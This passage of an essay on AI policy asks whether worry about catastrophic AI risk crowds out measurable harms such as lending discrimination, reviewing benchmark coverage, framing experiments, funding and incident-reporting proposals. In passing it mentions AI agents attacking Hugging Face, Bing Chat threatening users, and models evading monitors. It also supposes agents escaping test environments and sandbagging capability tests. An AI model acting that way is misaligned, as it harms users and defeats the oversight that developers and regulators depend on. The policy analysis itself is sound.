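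A second possible mechanism is sympathy for particular people. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested this in *Sympathy and callousness*. Experimenters paid 121 people in a student centre in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them each a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children to relieve a food crisis in Africa. Some letters gave statistics about hunger, while others had a picture and a short description of one little girl. People who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for people who read the statistics.

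Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson cut the average gift for the girl to $1.36, but gifts in response to the statistics averaged $1.26, hardly more than without the lesson. If the same happened with AI, explaining to people that they neglect statistical victims might only make them care less about the victims they can see.

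A story about a girl tells donors what her life is like as well as who she is. An earlier study, *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), removed that extra information. It asked people to donate towards a house for a needy family, and told some that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it was about to choose. Nobody learned which family it was, but people gave more when the charity had already chosen. This is close to the difference between Countrywide's borrowers, whose identities were fixed before anyone had traced them, and the unknown victims of a future cyberattack.

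Extinction is a harder case for this theory. Small and colleagues note that people also respond to proportions, so ten deaths in a village of 200 cause more alarm than ten in a country of millions. A single named girl is her whole group, one victim out of one. Extinction would also kill everyone in the group, so sensitivity to proportions should increase concern about it, while the lack of any particular victim should reduce that concern.

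The evidence for the effect has also become weaker. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 and found no effect. In the original, whether people were shown the girl or the statistics accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in donations. The replication's estimate was zero, and its results suggest that anything above 0.3 per cent is unlikely. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. That study measured support for policies as well as donations, which makes it more relevant to what governments do. It would be unwise to base a theory of AI policy on the original result.

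Court rules are a firmer reason that identifiable harms get attention. US federal courts generally hear private claims only from people who have suffered an injury or are about to. A borrower who paid too much can sue, or the government can sue on her behalf, as it did over Countrywide's loans. Nobody can claim damages for a catastrophe that has not happened, but a precursor can give the authorities an event to bring a case over. California sued OpenAI only after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

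### Dread and enormous stakes

People can worry about a possible catastrophe even when there are no records of harm. Psychologists have long found that people worry more about unfamiliar hazards they dread, such as nuclear accidents, than the number of past deaths would predict. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI systems as if they were people may make a hostile machine easier to imagine, but notes that nobody has established how much this matters.

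Very large stakes can also crowd out other harms for people who pride themselves on calculation. Müller and Spielkamp object that, by this reasoning, even a 1 per cent chance of affecting a practically infinite number of future people would outweigh any present harm, however good the evidence of discrimination became. This is a good objection to funders who accept such calculations, but many people worry about catastrophic AI risk without counting future generations. Someone who thinks AI might kill a billion people now alive already has enough reason to worry.

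Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure for AI regulation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. They argue that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed. If they are right, campaigners who fear a catastrophe could gain support by talking about harms that people already recognise.

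### What 194,955 test questions cover

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and an accompanying code of practice lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that might contribute to large-scale harm. Prandi and colleagues examined how much of this list six common benchmarks cover. The benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched the experts' more closely than those of two other models, then labelled the whole set.

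| What the question tests | Number of questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004% |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 | 0% |
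| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 | 0% |
| Ability to do AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one question can test several things. Prandi and colleagues describe them as shares of the questions relevant to the code, but dividing their counts for each benchmark by its total number of questions gives the same figures.

Hallucination dominates largely because of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. Gemini counted 88,648 of its questions as tests of hallucination, since a model that gets a fact wrong has stated a falsehood. But MMLU was designed to measure knowledge, so most of the questions in the top row are ordinary tests of ability. They don't show that developers were preoccupied with false statements, and they are weaker evidence than they first seem that researchers test whatever is easy to test.

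The figure for bias depends heavily on the choice of one benchmark. BBQ, a set of questions written to detect social stereotypes, supplies 96.4 per cent of the questions on bias. Without it, the average share for bias would have fallen from 17 per cent to about 2. Choosing different benchmarks could also have filled some of the empty rows. Prandi and colleagues' survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, an organisation concerned with biological threats, but those tests are not among the six.

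The zeros come partly from the kind of test the study covers. A written question with a fixed answer can show whether a model knows some biology, but it's a poor test of whether a model can evade its monitors. Developers and government institutes study such abilities by giving a model tools and a simulated computer. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised, often confidential tests, but they complain that the public evidence leaves these out. That complaint was stronger when they published in August 2025 than it is now. OpenAI, for example, has since published results on whether its Astra model can evade monitors.

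Labelling errors matter less. Gemini missed about a quarter of the capability labels the experts had assigned, so a count of zero might really be a handful of questions, but it is very unlikely to be thousands.

Crowding out means that work on one subject reduced work on another, which even a perfect count could not show. Nobody has shown that the people who wrote BBQ would otherwise have written tests for loss of control. Tests of social harm are scarce too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports for seven kinds of social impact and found that each kind was missing from between 50 and 92 per cent of them. Work on performance more plausibly competes with both concerns. Casper and colleagues cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values such as accuracy and efficiency appeared far more often than users' rights or ethical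 principles.

### Headlines about extinction

Researchers can test the opposite claim, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, by randomly assigning what people read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated the different risks.

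The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Experiment | What people rated about immediate harms | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
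| February 2024, 3,000 Americans | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| May 2024 | Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June 2024, 4,800 Americans | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | Their impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| June 2024 | Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

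*P* is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figures correct for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance.

Only one of the six changes matches the direction the distraction claim predicts. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. This drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. The published figures imply a margin of error for June that runs from a fall of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a real fall as large as May's is unlikely. The experiments differed, though, in that participants in May rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, while those in June rated all of them.

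The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to support a third view, that someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI will usually worry more about the others too. The February result fits this view, because headlines about extinction also raised concern about immediate harms. But the later increases were small enough to be chance, so the experiments are better evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't distract people from the others than that it makes them worry more about them.

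The findings also cover only what individuals think a few minutes after reading five headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, a participant could give both kinds of risk the highest rating, whereas a legislature has limited sitting days and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise considers the result evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in regulators, funders or the agendas of institutions.

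### Budgets, laws and research agendas

Critics often say that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment, and so has distracted from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks separately whether hype and investment grew, whether talk of existential risk caused the growth, and whether the growth reduced work on present harms. Hype and investment plainly grew. But ChatGPT's release could have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk, and more investment need not mean less work on bias.

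The same questions weaken much of the evidence about funding. Müller and Spielkamp point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, a figure from a 2023 overview. The sum shows that the foundation takes the subject seriously, but not that anyone working on discrimination lost a grant, because the foundation might otherwise have spent the money on global health, another of its main causes. To measure displacement, an analyst would need to compare how much funders gave to work on present harms before and after they took up catastrophic risk, and ideally compare that change with the change among similar funders who never did.

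Müller and Spielkamp give more specific evidence about legislators. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access to an important office, but it would be evidence of distraction only if Heinrich had then done less about present harms than he would have without the adviser.

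The timing of laws can mislead in the same way. California's law on catastrophic risk came shortly before the federal government dropped disparate impact from its lending regulation, but that doesn't show that the new worry displaced the old one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau based its decision on its reading of the lending statute, and would probably have done the same if nobody had ever worried about AI.

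Research by companies provides better support for the claim that present harms are getting less attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading AI companies with six universities, using 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, that attention to bias and other problems of models in use had waned, and that there were large gaps in research on finance and healthcare. However, work on alignment includes making a chatbot follow ordinary instructions, so the shift is not simply from studying discrimination to studying extinction. Companies can also do this work on their own models without any data about customers, and it makes their products more useful. Those reasons would be enough to explain the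 shift even if no one at the companies feared a catastrophe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the clearest case of an institution choosing to focus on less certain risks. It dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias to concentrate on "emerging risks". Bengio and colleagues thought rigorous analysis could be especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and they wanted to complement other assessments, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. Here weak evidence was a reason to give a risk more attention, which counts against any general rule that measurable harms crowd out unmeasured ones.

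Whether dropping bias from the safety report harmed work on the subject depends on what else policymakers read. If the United Nations panel examines discrimination thoroughly, the two bodies have divided the work. Otherwise, governments that rely on the safety report will learn less about a well-documented harm than they did in 2025. The new edition still has chapters on fraud, manipulation and jobs, so it didn't drop bias merely because bias is a present harm.

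### Records that the law creates

Whether a harm can be measured often depends on the law, though these arguments treat measurability as a property of the harm itself. Suppose a woman gets a mortgage and a car loan from the same American bank. The bank must report her race for the mortgage, but it generally may not ask about her race for the car loan. If the bank overcharges Black customers on both, a researcher can look for the overcharging directly in the mortgage data, but has to guess each car buyer's race from her name and address. Congress and regulators have made the mortgage overcharge much easier to detect, even though the harm to the customer may be identical.

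The ban had a sensible purpose, since a loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's race will find it harder to discriminate by race. But without information about race, it is also harder to catch an officer who guesses, or software that gives Black applicants worse terms without using race at all. Governments have to choose how much of one protection to give up for the other.

Public attention can also lead to data collection, as it did with mortgage records. Activists' complaints about redlining led to the disclosure law, and the uproar over the first figures on race released under it led the Boston Fed to collect more data.

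When no law determines what can be measured, companies do. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues report that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and managerial decisions that had led to it. Researchers' backgrounds also affect what gets measured. Studies of fairness in AI reflect Western concerns with race and gender, and Casper and colleagues cite work arguing that this leads researchers to neglect divisions important in India, such as caste. BBQ, which supplied nearly all the questions on bias in Prandi and colleagues' study, covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. Caste discrimination could therefore go largely unmeasured even though it is observable.

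Requiring developers to report incidents involving AI agents could provide some of the evidence that disclosure provided about mortgages. Investigators would have names, dates and causes, and legislators who ask for evidence would have something to examine. The reports would be most useful if they also included how often nothing went wrong, just as mortgage lenders report the loans they approve. Suppose developers report 50 escapes from test environments in a million runs one year, and 100 escapes in 10 million runs the next. A log of escapes alone would make the second year look worse because the number doubled, even though the rate fell from 5 to 1 in 100,000.

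Such a log still could not measure the risk of catastrophe, because an escape is at most the beginning of one. If none of those 150 escapes led to a catastrophe, the formula used earlier for years without one gives an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the chance that any given escape leads to one. At that rate, there would be an 86 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 100 escapes. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but the reasons for thinking it lower would have to come from outside the log.

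Reporting could also create an imbalance of the kind Casper and colleagues describe. Once regulators publish the number of escapes each year, developers will want to reduce it, and they may neglect failures that leave no obvious trace, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. If a developer trains its agents never to leave their test environments, the agents may become safer, or they may only learn to avoid the one kind of misbehaviour that the developer has to report.
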